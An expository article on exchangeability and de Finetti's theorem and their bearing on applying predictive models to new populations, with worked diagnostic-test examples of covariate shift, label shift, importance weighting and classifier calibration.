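# Exchangeability and the limits of applying predictions to new populations

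## How observed cases bear on a new one: exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

In probability theory, a set of observations is exchangeable for a person if she assigns them the same joint probability in any order. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s to explain how someone can learn about future cases from past ones. Bayesian statistics and parts of machine learning now rely on it. Learning from past cases is a practical problem when, for example, a hospital trains a model on last year's patients and uses it on this year's, or lends it to another hospital. The old records support a prediction about a new patient only if she resembles the earlier patients in some specific way.

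In their classic paper *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1979) argued that inference takes a person from data on some units to a claim about one more unit. Standard procedures concentrate on the data and tend to neglect their connection with the new unit. A doctor who has records on 80 patients ultimately wants to know about the patient in her waiting room. On this view, even a parameter such as a recovery rate is only an intermediate step in making a prediction about that patient.

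Some vocabulary will be needed throughout. A unit is one case about which someone observes or predicts something, such as a patient, an image or a user request. Its features, X, are what one knows when making the prediction, and its outcome, Y, is what one wants to predict. The training data come from the source population, and the model goes to work on the target population. A distribution shift is a difference between the two in the joint distribution of X and Y. It has three standard kinds:

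- Covariate shift: the distribution of X changes while that of Y given X stays the same, as when a clinic's patients grow older but the risk at each age does not move.
- Label shift: the distribution of Y changes while that of X given Y stays the same, as when a disease spreads but produces the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: the distribution of Y given X changes, as when a new treatment lowers the risk of patients who look the same on paper.

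### Units whose order does not matter

Lindley and Novick use "probability" for the number a person would assign to an event given what she knows. In that sense, n units are exchangeable in a quantity Y if the joint probability p(Y₁, …, Yₙ) is the same under every permutation of the units. A further unit is exchangeable with them if all n + 1 units meet the same condition. For example, if three patients each either recover (1) or do not (0), then p(1,1,0) = p(1,0,1) = p(0,1,1), and the three sequences with a single recovery are also equally probable. The probability depends on how many patients recover, not on which ones.

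*Exchangeable beliefs*, a chapter of an online textbook on inference for data science, contrasts two collections of 1,000 units. One consists of similar-sized rocks from a single crater on Mars, some of which contain the iron mineral haematite. The other consists of the daily changes in a stock's closing price over 1,000 consecutive days. Suppose the value of unit 735 is missing and one can look up 100 others. For the stock, most people would ask for the days closest to day 735. For the rocks, an arbitrary selection would do, and mixing up their order would lose little information. Order might still help slightly with the rocks, but treating them as exchangeable means judging that the gain is too small to bother with.

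A full set of beliefs about 1,000 yes/no units takes around 10³⁰⁰ separate probabilities, but only 1,000 if the units are judged exchangeable. This judgement also lets observed units inform beliefs about unobserved ones. Suppose someone gives each rock a probability of 0.75 of containing haematite, and any two rocks a probability of 0.60 of both containing it. The remaining probabilities for a pair are then 0.15 for each of the two mixed cases and 0.10 for neither. If one rock turns out to contain haematite, the probability for the other rises to 0.60/0.75 = 0.80, and if it does not, the probability falls to 0.15/0.25 = 0.60.

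Anyone who shuffles training data before fitting a model also judges the data exchangeable, usually without saying so. Shuffling discards the order, which is harmless only if the order held no useful information. *Exchangeable beliefs* extends this to all supervised and unsupervised learning, but a model can still use the order within each unit. For example, a forecaster can cut a price series into windows, put the previous 30 days into X, and shuffle the windows. She then treats the windows, rather than the individual days, as exchangeable.

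Units are exchangeable with respect to a named quantity, so they can be exchangeable in X and not in Y. Lindley and Novick find the statistician Ronald Fisher's older idea, that units belong to a common population, vaguer on this point. In one of their examples, a new patient takes a diagnostic test, and 40% of the earlier patients who tested positive had the disease. A doctor who judges the new patient exchangeable with the earlier ones in both test result and disease can adopt 40% as her probability that he has the disease if he tests positive. If he comes from a city where the disease is more common, she cannot use that figure, even if his body reacts to the test just as theirs did.

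Exchangeability in X and in Y separately is still not enough for prediction. Let X be the toss of a fair coin for each of 2,000 units. Let Y equal X for the first thousand and the opposite of X for the second thousand. The X values are exchangeable on their own, and so are the Y values, because each is a run of fair tosses, but the pairs are not exchangeable. A model fitted to the first thousand units would predict Y = X and get all of the second thousand wrong, even though neither the features nor the outcomes, taken alone, had changed in distribution. This is concept shift, and a check on the features alone would miss it.

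### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti worked out what a person commits herself to when she judges a potentially endless sequence exchangeable. For outcomes that are either 1 or 0, the probability of any particular sequence of n outcomes with s ones must have the form

P(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(θ)

Here θ is the long-run frequency of ones in the unlimited sequence. By the theorem, the proportion of ones converges to this limit with probability one. If she knew θ, the outcomes would be independent for her, like tosses of a coin with that bias, and the sequence would have probability θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. She does not know θ, so she averages this probability over the values θ might have, weighted by her prior π, which expresses what she believes about θ before she sees any data. An exchangeable sequence is therefore a mixture of independent sequences. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in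 *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, give the general version, in which an unknown limiting distribution replaces θ and the observations need not be yes/no.

*Inference about frequencies* (2024), a later chapter of the same textbook, gives an example in which an observation affects a prediction only by changing beliefs about the frequency. Someone assigns a 75% probability to two thirds of the Martian rocks containing haematite and a 25% probability to half of them containing it. Her probability that the next rock contains haematite is 2/3 × 0.75 + 1/2 × 0.25 = 62.5%. She then examines one rock and finds no haematite. By Bayes's theorem, her probability for "two thirds" falls from 75% to about 66.7%, which lowers her probability for the next rock to 61.1%.

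The same calculation works for a continuous prior. The predictive probability of a further positive is the probability of the observed sequence with one more positive added, divided by the probability of the observed sequence itself. With a uniform prior, which gives equal weight to equal stretches of θ between 0 and 1, the integral in the theorem equals s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!, and the ratio simplifies to

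P(Yₙ₊₁ = 1 | s positives in n units) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

After 30 positives in 100 units, the predictive probability is 31/102, or about 0.30. The observed frequency has moved very slightly towards one half.

Lindley and Novick write that with large n the probability for a new unit is the frequency in the data. This is true if the prior puts some weight around the observed frequency, but exchangeability alone does not guarantee that. If the believer in "two thirds or one half" sees the same 30 positives in 100 rocks, nearly all her weight moves to one half, the nearer of the only two frequencies she allows, and she predicts 0.50 for the next rock. Her beliefs are exchangeable and her arithmetic is correct, but no amount of data can take her prediction below one half, because her prior excluded every lower frequency.

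Rougier (2015), in *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’, and population inference*, bounds how much the prior matters in a given case. For outcomes with k possible values, the rule becomes (h + 1)/(n + k), where h is the number of times the value in question has occurred. The bound depends on how probable each tally that one further unit could produce was before any data came in. In the example, these tallies are 31 positives in 101 units and 30 in 101. If the most probable tally was 1 + β times as probable as the least, the total variation distance between the rule's predictions and the person's exact ones is at most β/2, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by no more than that. A uniform prior makes every tally from 0 to 101 equally probable, so β is zero and the rule is exact. If β is 0.2, the rule can be off by at most 10 percentage points. For someone who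 is certain that all units share one value but unsure which, β is infinite and the bound is useless, though a single observation would tell her the value of every unit.

### Independence and identical distribution

Textbooks usually assume that data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning independent given an unknown θ. To a person who does not know θ, the units are exchangeable but not independent, since each carries information about θ and so about the rest. If the units were independent in her probability assessment, her prediction for the next one would ignore all the earlier ones, as Fortini and Petrone point out. A person who already knows that θ is 0.3, for example, gives the next unit a probability of 0.3 whatever the previous hundred did.

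This dependence need not be physical. Fortini and Petrone give the example of an urn from which someone draws balls with replacement. The urn's composition is fixed, and no draw influences another. An observer who does not know the composition still revises her prediction after each draw. Her probabilities are the same as if a random process had first picked the composition from her prior, although no such process took place. Exchangeability in de Finetti's sense describes the observer's information about the urn, so two observers with different information may disagree about whether the draws are exchangeable without either being mistaken.

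Identical distribution is a weaker condition than exchangeability. Exchangeable units all have the same probability of a positive, but units can share that probability without being exchangeable. Suppose that it rains on half of all days and that each day's weather repeats the previous day's with probability 0.9. Each day then has a 0.5 probability of rain. Yet the sequence rain, rain, dry has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045, while rain, dry, rain has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. Both sequences contain two rainy days and one dry day, but the first is nine times as probable, so order matters and the days are not exchangeable.

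### Finite sequences

Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, thought infinite sequences had no place in applications because nobody has ever observed one. But de Finetti's formula can fail for a fixed number of units. If a coin toss decides which of two boxes gets a prize, the boxes are exchangeable, because (1,0) and (0,1) each have probability 1/2. But (1,1) has probability zero, which in a mixture of independent sequences would require θ to be zero for certain, and then neither box would hold a prize. In such a mixture, one positive can never make the next less likely, whereas here a prize in one box rules out a prize in the other.

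Rougier proves a version that does hold for finite sequences. Take m exchangeable yes/no units and let r be the unknown number of positives among them. Given r, observing units one after another is like drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, and the probability of a particular sequence of n outcomes with s positives is

P(Y₁ = y₁, …, Yₙ = yₙ) = Σᵣ wᵣ C(m − n, r − s)/C(m, r)

where wᵣ is the probability that exactly r of the m units are positive and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One loses the independence given the frequency, because each draw changes what remains in the urn. One also loses any hold on unit m + 1. The two boxes show how serious that can be: no third box could join them on the same terms, since three boxes cannot contain exactly one prize in every pair.

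The loss is slight when the observed units are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, cites a result of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that if a short exchangeable sequence can be extended to one of length k, the mixture formula holds for it approximately, with an error that shrinks like 1/k. A hundred patients from a city of a million are therefore close to the infinite case. The infinite theorem itself applies to a stream of model requests with no fixed end, but only if the judgement of exchangeability covers every future request, which is a demanding judgement to make in advance.

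Vovk asks how much exchangeability and the IID assumption differ. For infinite sequences there is practically no difference, and a statistical test that rejects one at a given significance level also rejects the other. For a fixed number N of observations, the difference can be very large. Suppose the observations are the numbers from 1 to N, each appearing exactly once. An exchangeable distribution can make this certain, as with a shuffled pack of numbered cards, but an IID distribution gives it a probability of at most N!/Nᴺ, which is about 0.6% for N = 7. Seven such observations are therefore enough to reject IID at the 1% level, yet they give no evidence against exchangeability. The difference is smaller for yes/no outcomes but still noticeable. If 1,000 coin tosses are IID, the probability of exactly 500 heads is at most 2.52%, whatever the coin's bias, but this result is still fully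 consistent with exchangeability.

The difference between exchangeability and IID matters less for prediction than it appears from these figures. Conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible outcomes with a guaranteed error rate, needs only exchangeability. With N observations including the new one, however, it cannot give informative sets at an error rate below 1/N, whereas in the numbered-cards example IID allows error rates that shrink exponentially. But according to Vovk, a set predictor valid under IID can be turned into a conformal one with similar sets, unless the data look untypical of IID.

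As Vovk remarks, a finite data set can easily be made exchangeable by randomly permuting it. This requires no assumption about where the data came from, though the permuted sequence may be far from IID. A randomly held-out part of the data therefore gives a fair test of a model fitted to the rest. But a patient who arrives next month was not included in that permutation, so whether she is exchangeable with the patients on file is a separate judgement.

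## Exchangeability within groups and given known features

Treating all units as exchangeable is often too strong a judgement. Two hospitals may serve patients similar enough for each hospital's records to be useful to the other, yet mixing the two sets of records would lose information. In 1938 de Finetti proposed partial exchangeability for such cases, where units are exchangeable within each of several groups but not across them. Reordering units within a group leaves the joint probability of all the observations unchanged, but swapping units between groups may change it.

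De Finetti's example, which Fortini and Petrone translate in part, is the tossing of two coins. If the coins look exactly alike, one may judge all the tosses exchangeable. If they are completely different, the tosses form two separate sequences, and neither is informative about the other. If they are almost alike, tosses of the first coin still influence the probabilities one assigns to tosses of the second, and vice versa, but less directly. The groups could also be tosses of the same coin by two people or at two temperatures.

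### One long-run frequency for each group

If the sequence of units in each group could go on without end, de Finetti's theorem extends to partial exchangeability, and each group gets its own long-run frequency. For yes/no outcomes in two groups, let θ be the frequency in group A and φ the frequency in group B. The probability of a particular sequence of m outcomes in A with a positives, together with a particular sequence of n outcomes in B with b positives, is

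P = ∫ θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵐ⁻ᵃ φᵇ(1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᵇ dπ(θ, φ)

Given both frequencies, all the outcomes are independent. The joint prior π(θ, φ) represents a person's beliefs about the two frequencies, including how much learning one would change her beliefs about the other. Results in A can change her predictions for B only through this prior.

For example, suppose each group's frequency of positives is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. Three people agree on this but assign different probabilities to the two groups having the same frequency. They see 7 positives in 10 units from A, and later some units from B. Their probabilities that the next unit in B is positive are as follows.

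| Prior probability that the frequencies are equal | After A's 10 units | After 3 positives in 10 units from B as well | After 30 positives in 100 units from B instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 (always equal) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The person in the first row treats A's results as uninformative about B. The person in the last row judges all the units exchangeable, so she in effect pools them. After 7 positives in 10 from A and 3 in 10 from B, she has 10 in 20 and predicts 0.50. If both groups kept growing at the same rate, with 70% positives in A and 30% in B, she would keep predicting 0.50 for both. The person in the middle row uses A's results to predict B at first, then relies more on B's own results as they accumulate.

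Fortini and Petrone give the general result that, as a group's own observations accumulate, data from other groups stop improving predictions about it. Until then, a person estimating the group's long-run frequency expects her squared error to be no larger if she uses data from all the groups than if she uses data from that group alone. But this expectation comes from her own prior. If she overrates the similarity between groups A and B, A's data can make her predictions for B worse.

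A model applied at a new hospital has no outcomes from that hospital, like the three people in the first column of predictions. Those people have seen the same data and made no errors, yet their answers range from 0.50 to 0.69. A's records cannot show which of them is right about B, although hierarchical models can use records from many hospitals to learn about the link between hospitals.

### Given the features, or given the outcome

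Groups can be defined by features other than place, such as a positive test result or the presence of disease. Under Lindley and Novick's definition of conditional exchangeability, units are exchangeable in Y given X if p(Y₁, …, Yₙ | X₁ = … = Xₙ = x) is the same under every permutation of the units, for every value x. They are exchangeable in X given Y if p(X₁, …, Xₙ | Y₁ = … = Yₙ = y) is the same under every permutation, for every value y.

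In the table below, X is a test result and Y is whether the patient has the disease. The home city's figures are those that give the 40% in Lindley and Novick's diagnostic-test example, and the other two cities are invented for comparison. The counts are long-run proportions per 100 patients.

| | Home city | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, positive test | 16 | 40 | 28 |
| Diseased, negative test | 4 | 10 | 2 |
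| Healthy, positive test | 24 | 15 | 42 |
| Healthy, negative test | 56 | 35 | 28 |
| Positive tests among the diseased | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Positive tests among the healthy | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Disease among those testing positive | 40% | 73% | 40% |
| Disease among those testing negative | 7% | 22% | 7% |

The second city shows label shift. A patient from there is exchangeable with the home patients in X given Y but not in Y given X, and her chance of disease after a positive result is 73%, compared with 40% at home. The third city shows covariate shift, where the reverse holds. The chance of disease after a positive result is 40% there, as at home, but more people test positive, and the rates of positive results among diseased and healthy people differ from those at home. So neither kind of conditional exchangeability implies the other.

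Both assumptions can hold only if nothing has shifted, at least when all four combinations of test result and disease status occur. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of disease after a positive test equal the odds before the test multiplied by 80/30. If the odds after the test and the ratio 80/30 both match the home city's, the prevalence must match too. A doctor who knows the prevalence is different has to give up at least one of the assumptions.

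### What a doctor may take from the records

Suppose a new patient tests positive. The doctor can use the home city's 40% if she judges the patient exchangeable with the home patients in Y given X. The doctor does not need to know how common positive tests are where the patient lives. She would need that only to predict for a patient whose result is not yet known, by averaging 40% and 7%, weighted by the local shares of positive and negative results.

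If she judges the patient exchangeable in X given Y, the records give her 80% and 30%, the probabilities of a positive test with and without the disease. The probability p that this patient had the disease before the test must come from somewhere else, such as a local survey or the doctor's own judgement. Then

P(disease | positive) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))

This gives a 73% probability of disease after a positive test in the second city, where p is 0.5, and 40% in the home city, where p is 0.2. Lindley and Novick complain that statisticians tend to skip p. These statisticians treat disease and health as two hypotheses and compare 80% with 30%, so a positive result seems to favour disease. But below a prevalence of about 27%, disease remains less probable than health even after a positive test, and above about 78% it remains more probable even after a negative one. At the home city's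 20%, the test never changes which diagnosis is more probable, so Lindley and Novick conclude that it is useless there. That conclusion is too strong if one misdiagnosis is worse than the other, since a rise from 20% to 40% can be reason enough to treat a dangerous disease.

A judgement of exchangeability can also hold for only one value of a feature. For example, the disease may be the same in two cities while their healthy residents differ in ways that affect the test. The doctor may then use the 80% from the records but not the 30%, so she needs two numbers from elsewhere instead of one.

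The definition works better for a single new unit than for several at once, because it restricts only cases in which all the units share the same value of the conditioning quantity. For example, it does not determine the joint probability for one vaccinated and one unvaccinated person in the same household, where one person's vaccination may protect the other. Lindley and Novick offer a stronger definition for such cases, which requires the joint distribution of one quantity given the other to stay the same when units are relabelled, whatever mix of values they have. The weaker definition is enough if units do not affect one another.

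Choosing what to condition on is also a judgement. In Lindley and Novick's set of 80 patients, 50% of the treated recovered and 40% of the untreated. But among the men, 60% recovered with treatment and 70% without, and among the women, 20% recovered with treatment and 30% without. The treatment looks better overall only because men recovered more often with or without it, and they made up three quarters of the treated but one quarter of the untreated. A doctor who judges a new patient's recovery exchangeable with that of these patients, given sex and treatment, should prefer no treatment, even if she does not know the patient's sex. If the patient is equally likely to be male or female, the chance of recovery is 40% with treatment and 50% without.

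The same numbers can justify the opposite choice if treatment and control become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and sex becomes whether the plant grew tall. Unlike sex, which is fixed before treatment, height is a result of the variety. A farmer would judge a new plant exchangeable with the observed plants in height and yield together, given variety. The overall high-yield rates of 50% for white and 40% for black therefore apply, and she should plant the white variety.

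### The term in causal inference

Lindley and Novick avoided the word "cause" in explaining the difference between the patients and the plants, because they thought nobody had defined it well enough. Epidemiologists have since used "conditional exchangeability" for an explicitly causal condition on potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome a unit would have with a treatment and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it, and nobody observes both for the same unit. If Z is the treatment a unit actually received, the condition is that Y(1) and Y(0) are each independent of Z among units with the same X. This means that once X is known, learning whether a unit received the treatment doesn't help predict either potential outcome.

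Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020), in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*, use an example of HIV patients to explain how this relates to de Finetti's idea. Each patient has an initial count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, then either starts antiretroviral therapy or doesn't, and has a later count. Patients with low initial counts are more likely to start therapy. To predict the later count of a new patient who starts therapy in the usual way, we only need to judge her exchangeable with earlier patients who had the same initial count and also started. This is partial exchangeability, with one group for each combination of initial count and treatment.

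Showing that the therapy raises the count requires comparing treated and untreated patients. Suppose two patients had the same initial count, only one started the therapy, and we could swap their treatments. Saarela and colleagues require that the swap not change the probability of any pair of results, one for whoever is treated and one for whoever is not. If patients do not affect one another, this requirement implies the potential-outcome condition. The requirement fails if doctors also responded to signs of a weak immune system that the initial count does not capture, because the treated patient would then probably be the sicker of the two. Randomising the treatment ensures that the requirement holds, but in observational studies researchers have to assume it does, because it depends on things nobody measured.

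Saarela and colleagues argue that de Finetti's exchangeability is enough for causal inference, without adding potential outcomes. They note that Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, disputed its usefulness here because he thought probability theory alone was inadequate for causal reasoning. Their own construction partly supports him. To express the swap, they write the outcome as a function of treatment, measured features and unmeasured factors, and they acknowledge that this is essentially the same as a potential outcome. They therefore apply de Finetti's symmetry to results that include some nobody could have observed.

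Both notions matter when someone uses predictions to decide on treatment. Suppose a hospital stops letting its doctors decide and instead treats everyone below a certain initial count. The newly treated patients have the same X and Z as some earlier ones, but they were treated for a different reason. If the causal condition holds, the old frequencies for each combination of X and Z still apply under this or any other rule that assigns treatment by X alone. Otherwise, patients with the same X and Z may differ in factors that the doctors saw but the records omit, and the new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones even within the same group.

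### A classifier's outputs

Exchangeability in Y given X is easy to use when X is a test result with two values. When X is an image, hardly any two units share an X, so each group has about one member and almost all information comes from other groups. Dyrland, Lundervold and Porta Mana (2022), in *A probability calibrator for machine-learning classifiers*, address this by replacing the features with the output of a trained classifier. They use the output as a doctor uses a test result, estimating how probable each class is among units with that output.

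This requires units with known classes other than the training units, even if the training units and the new ones come from the same population. For example, a classifier that gives each unit the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set gets every training label right, because each training unit is its own nearest neighbour. It would do so even if the labels were fair coin tosses, but it would then be right only half the time on new units. Training units and new units can therefore be exchangeable in features and class but not in output and class, because a training unit's own label helped to determine its output.

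Held-out units avoid the problem because the classifier is a fixed function of the features once training is over. If the held-out units and a new unit are exchangeable in features and class, applying the same function to each leaves them exchangeable in output and class. Dyrland and colleagues require the calibration units to be exchangeable with the new one, and say the usual test set can serve if it resembles the cases that will occur in practice. They also use the calibration set to choose between classifiers. This does little harm with two candidates, but picking the best of thousands would let the calibration labels influence the outputs again.

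The calculation applies de Finetti's theorem to pairs of output and class. It considers every possible long-run distribution F of such pairs and gives each a weight w(F | D), which is larger the better F fits the calibration data D and the smoother it is. The probability of a class for a new unit is then

P(class | output, D) = ∫ F(class, output) w(F | D) dF / ∫ F(output) w(F | D) dF

The program approximates the integrals with 4,096 sampled distributions. This took 45 minutes for one classifier and 75 minutes for another. After that, converting each new output takes less than a second.

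Dyrland and colleagues tried this on a set of molecules, 9% of which were active against one protein and the rest inactive. They used 60% of the data to train and validate the classifiers, 20% for calibration and 20% to represent new cases. One classifier was a random forest, whose output is the share of its 200 decision trees that classify a molecule as active. An output of 0.3 corresponded to a 40% probability of being active, an output of 0.5 to about 75%, and an output of 1 to only 92%.

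Using the corrected probabilities with a weight for each kind of error raised the forest's accuracy only from 96.8% to 97.4% when all errors were weighted equally. When results for active molecules were weighted ten times as heavily, its score rose from 0.83 to 0.96, on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Not all of this gain came from calibration, because the ordinary method ignored the weights. Using the raw outputs in the same weighted calculation also helped, and sometimes did better than the calibrator, though not on average.

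The calibrator can also rely on exchangeability in the other direction, that of outputs given the class. Dyrland and colleagues removed most of the inactive molecules from the stand-in cases, so that two thirds of the rest were active. They then used only the distribution of outputs given the class, and supplied the new prevalence by hand. At that prevalence, an output that used to mean a 40% probability of being active means about 93%. Across many possible cost settings, the forest's median score fell from 0.97 to 0.83 with the ordinary method, but only from 0.974 to 0.967 with the calibrator. The test's design favoured the calibrator, because it received the correct prevalence and because the removal did not depend on the features, which left the distribution of features given the class unchanged.

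For cases where the outputs are distributed differently but classes relate to features as before, Dyrland and colleagues give a variant of the formula that still takes the class probabilities given the output from the calibration data. If the distribution of features given the class stays the same, so does the distribution of outputs given the class, because the output is a function of the features. But the class probabilities given the output can change even when those given the features do not. Suppose that half of the calibration molecules with an output of 0.3 have a 20% chance of being active and half have a 60% chance, so the calibrator gives 40%. If nine in ten molecules with that output in the target population are of the second kind, the correct figure is 56%, although no molecule's probability given its full features has changed.

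## What stays the same: two rival assumptions and what each implies

In Lindley and Novick's example, a diagnostic test is positive for 80% of diseased people and 30% of healthy people. To use the test in a second city, a doctor also needs to know the prevalence of the disease there. She could rely on a survey or her own judgement, or she could try to infer the prevalence from the second city's test results, even if nobody has checked which patients are ill.

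Suppose 55% of patients there test positive. Under label shift, the test is still positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, so the prevalence p satisfies 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55, which gives p = 0.50. Under covariate shift, the chance of disease given the test result stays the same instead, at 40% after a positive result and 6.7% after a negative one. The prevalence is then 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.067 = 0.25, half the estimate under label shift. The doctor has to choose an assumption before she can use the test results to estimate prevalence.

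### One positive rate, two prevalences

The difference is easier to follow with a more accurate test. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased people who test positive, is 0.8, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 0.9. The prevalence in the source population is 20%, so 200 of every 1,000 people have the disease, and 160 of them test positive. Of the 800 healthy people, 80 test positive. The probability of disease is therefore 160/240 = 0.67 after a positive result and 40/760 = 0.053 after a negative one.

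In the target population, 13.5% of people test positive, but nobody's diagnosis has been confirmed. Under covariate shift, the probability of disease is still 0.667 after a positive test and 0.0526 after a negative one. Out of 1,000 people, 135 test positive, and 135 × 0.667 = 90 of them have the disease. Of the 865 who test negative, 865 × 0.0526 = 45.5 have it. The total is 135.5 cases, a prevalence of about 13.6%.

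Under label shift, the sensitivity and specificity still apply, so the prevalence p satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.135. This simplifies to 0.7p = 0.035, so p is 5%. Out of 1,000 people, 50 have the disease and 40 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 950 healthy people. Someone who tests positive now has the disease with probability 40/135, or about 0.30.

| Per 1,000 people | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
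|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, positive test | 160 | 90 | 40 |
| Diseased, negative test | 40 | 45.5 | 10 |
| Healthy, positive test | 80 | 45 | 95 |
| Healthy, negative test | 720 | 819.5 | 855 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 13.6% | 5% |
| Disease among those testing positive | 67% | 67% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 66% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Both target columns have 135 positive and 865 negative results, so collecting more test results would not help anyone choose between the two assumptions. But the choice matters for treatment. Suppose a missed case is as bad as a false alarm. Under covariate shift, a doctor who diagnoses disease after every positive result is wrong for 9.1% of people, and one who never diagnoses it is wrong for 13.6%. Under label shift, the figures are 10.5% and 5%, so the doctor would do better to ignore the test and never diagnose disease.

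The distribution of Y given X and the distribution of X given Y may both have changed, in which case a positive rate of 13.5% is compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 100%.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If label shift holds, then with this sensitivity and specificity the positive rate must lie between 10% (if nobody is ill) and 80% (if everybody is). A rate of 7% in a large sample would therefore contradict label shift, but no positive rate could contradict covariate shift. Richer features allow a stricter check, because under label shift the target features must follow a mixture of the source distributions for each class. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) uses this relationship to estimate the class shares. Even if the features fit such a mixture, label shift may be false, because the distribution of Y given X could have changed in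 some other way that is consistent with the same feature distribution.

### Weighting the source cases

Covariate shift leaves the relationship between X and Y unchanged, but it is harmless only if the model gives the correct probabilities for every X, as Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) point out in *Shift Happens*. Other models fit some values of X better at the expense of others, and the balance depends on where the training units lie. Suppose Y is exactly the square of X, but the model can only multiply X by a constant. If half of the source units have X = 1 and half have X = 2, the constant with the smallest squared error is 1.8. If 90% of the target units have X = 1 and the other 10% have X = 2, the best constant there is about 1.3, and using it instead of 1.8 cuts the mean squared error in the target from 0.59 to 0.28.

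Importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced for this problem in 2000, makes the source data stand in for the target population. Each source unit gets the weight w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x), the probability of its features in the target population divided by their probability in the source population. For a model h with loss ℓ, the expected loss in the target population is

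E_T[ℓ(h(X), Y)] = Σ p_T(x) p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = Σ p_S(x) w(x) p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y) = E_S[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

where the sums run over all values of x and y. The derivation uses the same p(y|x) for both populations, which is the assumption of covariate shift. With the correct weights, the weighted average loss on source units is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss.

In the test example, each source patient with a positive result gets the weight 0.135/0.24 = 0.5625, and each with a negative result gets 0.865/0.76 = 1.138. If a doctor diagnoses disease after every positive result, the weights change her 80 false alarms per 1,000 patients to 45 and her 40 missed cases to 45.5. Her estimated error falls from 12% to 9.1%, which is correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, the true error is 10.5%, and she could not detect the difference from the calculation.

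With more features, the weights become hard to estimate. A common method is to train a second classifier to distinguish source units from target units and use its odds, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples, as the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) describes even approximating the joint distribution of an image's pixels as extremely difficult. Its experiments instead varied the ratio of cats to dogs, or of cars to trucks, and used that ratio as the measure of the shift.

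Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that any features that can occur in the target population must also occur in the source. If the source has no patients over 80, there are none to give more weight to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes an impossibility result for such cases. Matching the two feature distributions does not provide the labels missing from the source.

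Weak overlap can also be a serious problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 source patients are over 80, but half of the target patients are. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 25, and each of the others about 0.51. The usual measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted units that would give an average of about the same precision. Here it is only 78, because 20 people have half the total weight.

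*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) deals with cases where the weights have no upper limit. This can happen even when the two populations fully overlap, for example if both are normally distributed and the target's distribution is slightly wider.

One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which gives up some of the correction for greater stability. With a power of one half, the weights in the example become 5 and 0.71, and the effective sample size rises from 78 to 640. But patients over 80 then have only 12.5% of the total weight instead of 50%. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes two common ways to choose the power: Shimodaira's criterion and weighted cross-validation.

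*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) presents another remedy: computing the weights from a lower-dimensional summary of the features. Suppose there are ten independent, normally distributed features, and the mean of each differs by half a standard deviation between the two populations. Weights based on all ten give 1,000 source units an effective sample size of about 82. If only one feature affects the outcome, weights based on that feature alone raise it to about 779. However, the summary must keep all the information in the features that is relevant to the outcome. The classifier output in the earlier molecule example did not, since molecules with the same output had different chances of being active.

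### Estimating the target's class shares

Under label shift, each prediction needs a correction, even if the model was perfect in the source population. If r(y) is the share of class y in the target population divided by its share in the source, Bayes's theorem gives

P_T(y|x) = P_S(y|x) r(y) / Σ P_S(y′|x) r(y′)

where the sum runs over all classes y′. In the example, r is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for disease and 0.95/0.80 = 1.1875 for health. The probability of disease after a positive result becomes 0.667 × 0.25 / (0.667 × 0.25 + 0.333 × 1.1875) = 0.30, as before.

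The target class shares may come from outside the data. Heiser and colleagues describe a country that has records of how common each disease subtype is but has never measured the diagnostic markers the model uses. Without such records, two methods can estimate the shares from the model's outputs on unlabelled target units.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed one of them in 2018. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for units of each true class, which one measures on held-out source data. For the test, the matrix gives two equations:

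- 0.16 r(disease) + 0.08 r(health) = 0.135, for positive results
- 0.04 r(disease) + 0.72 r(health) = 0.865, for negative results

Their solution is 0.25 and 1.1875. The method needs only predicted classes, so it can still work even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, as long as the model makes the same kinds of errors in both populations.

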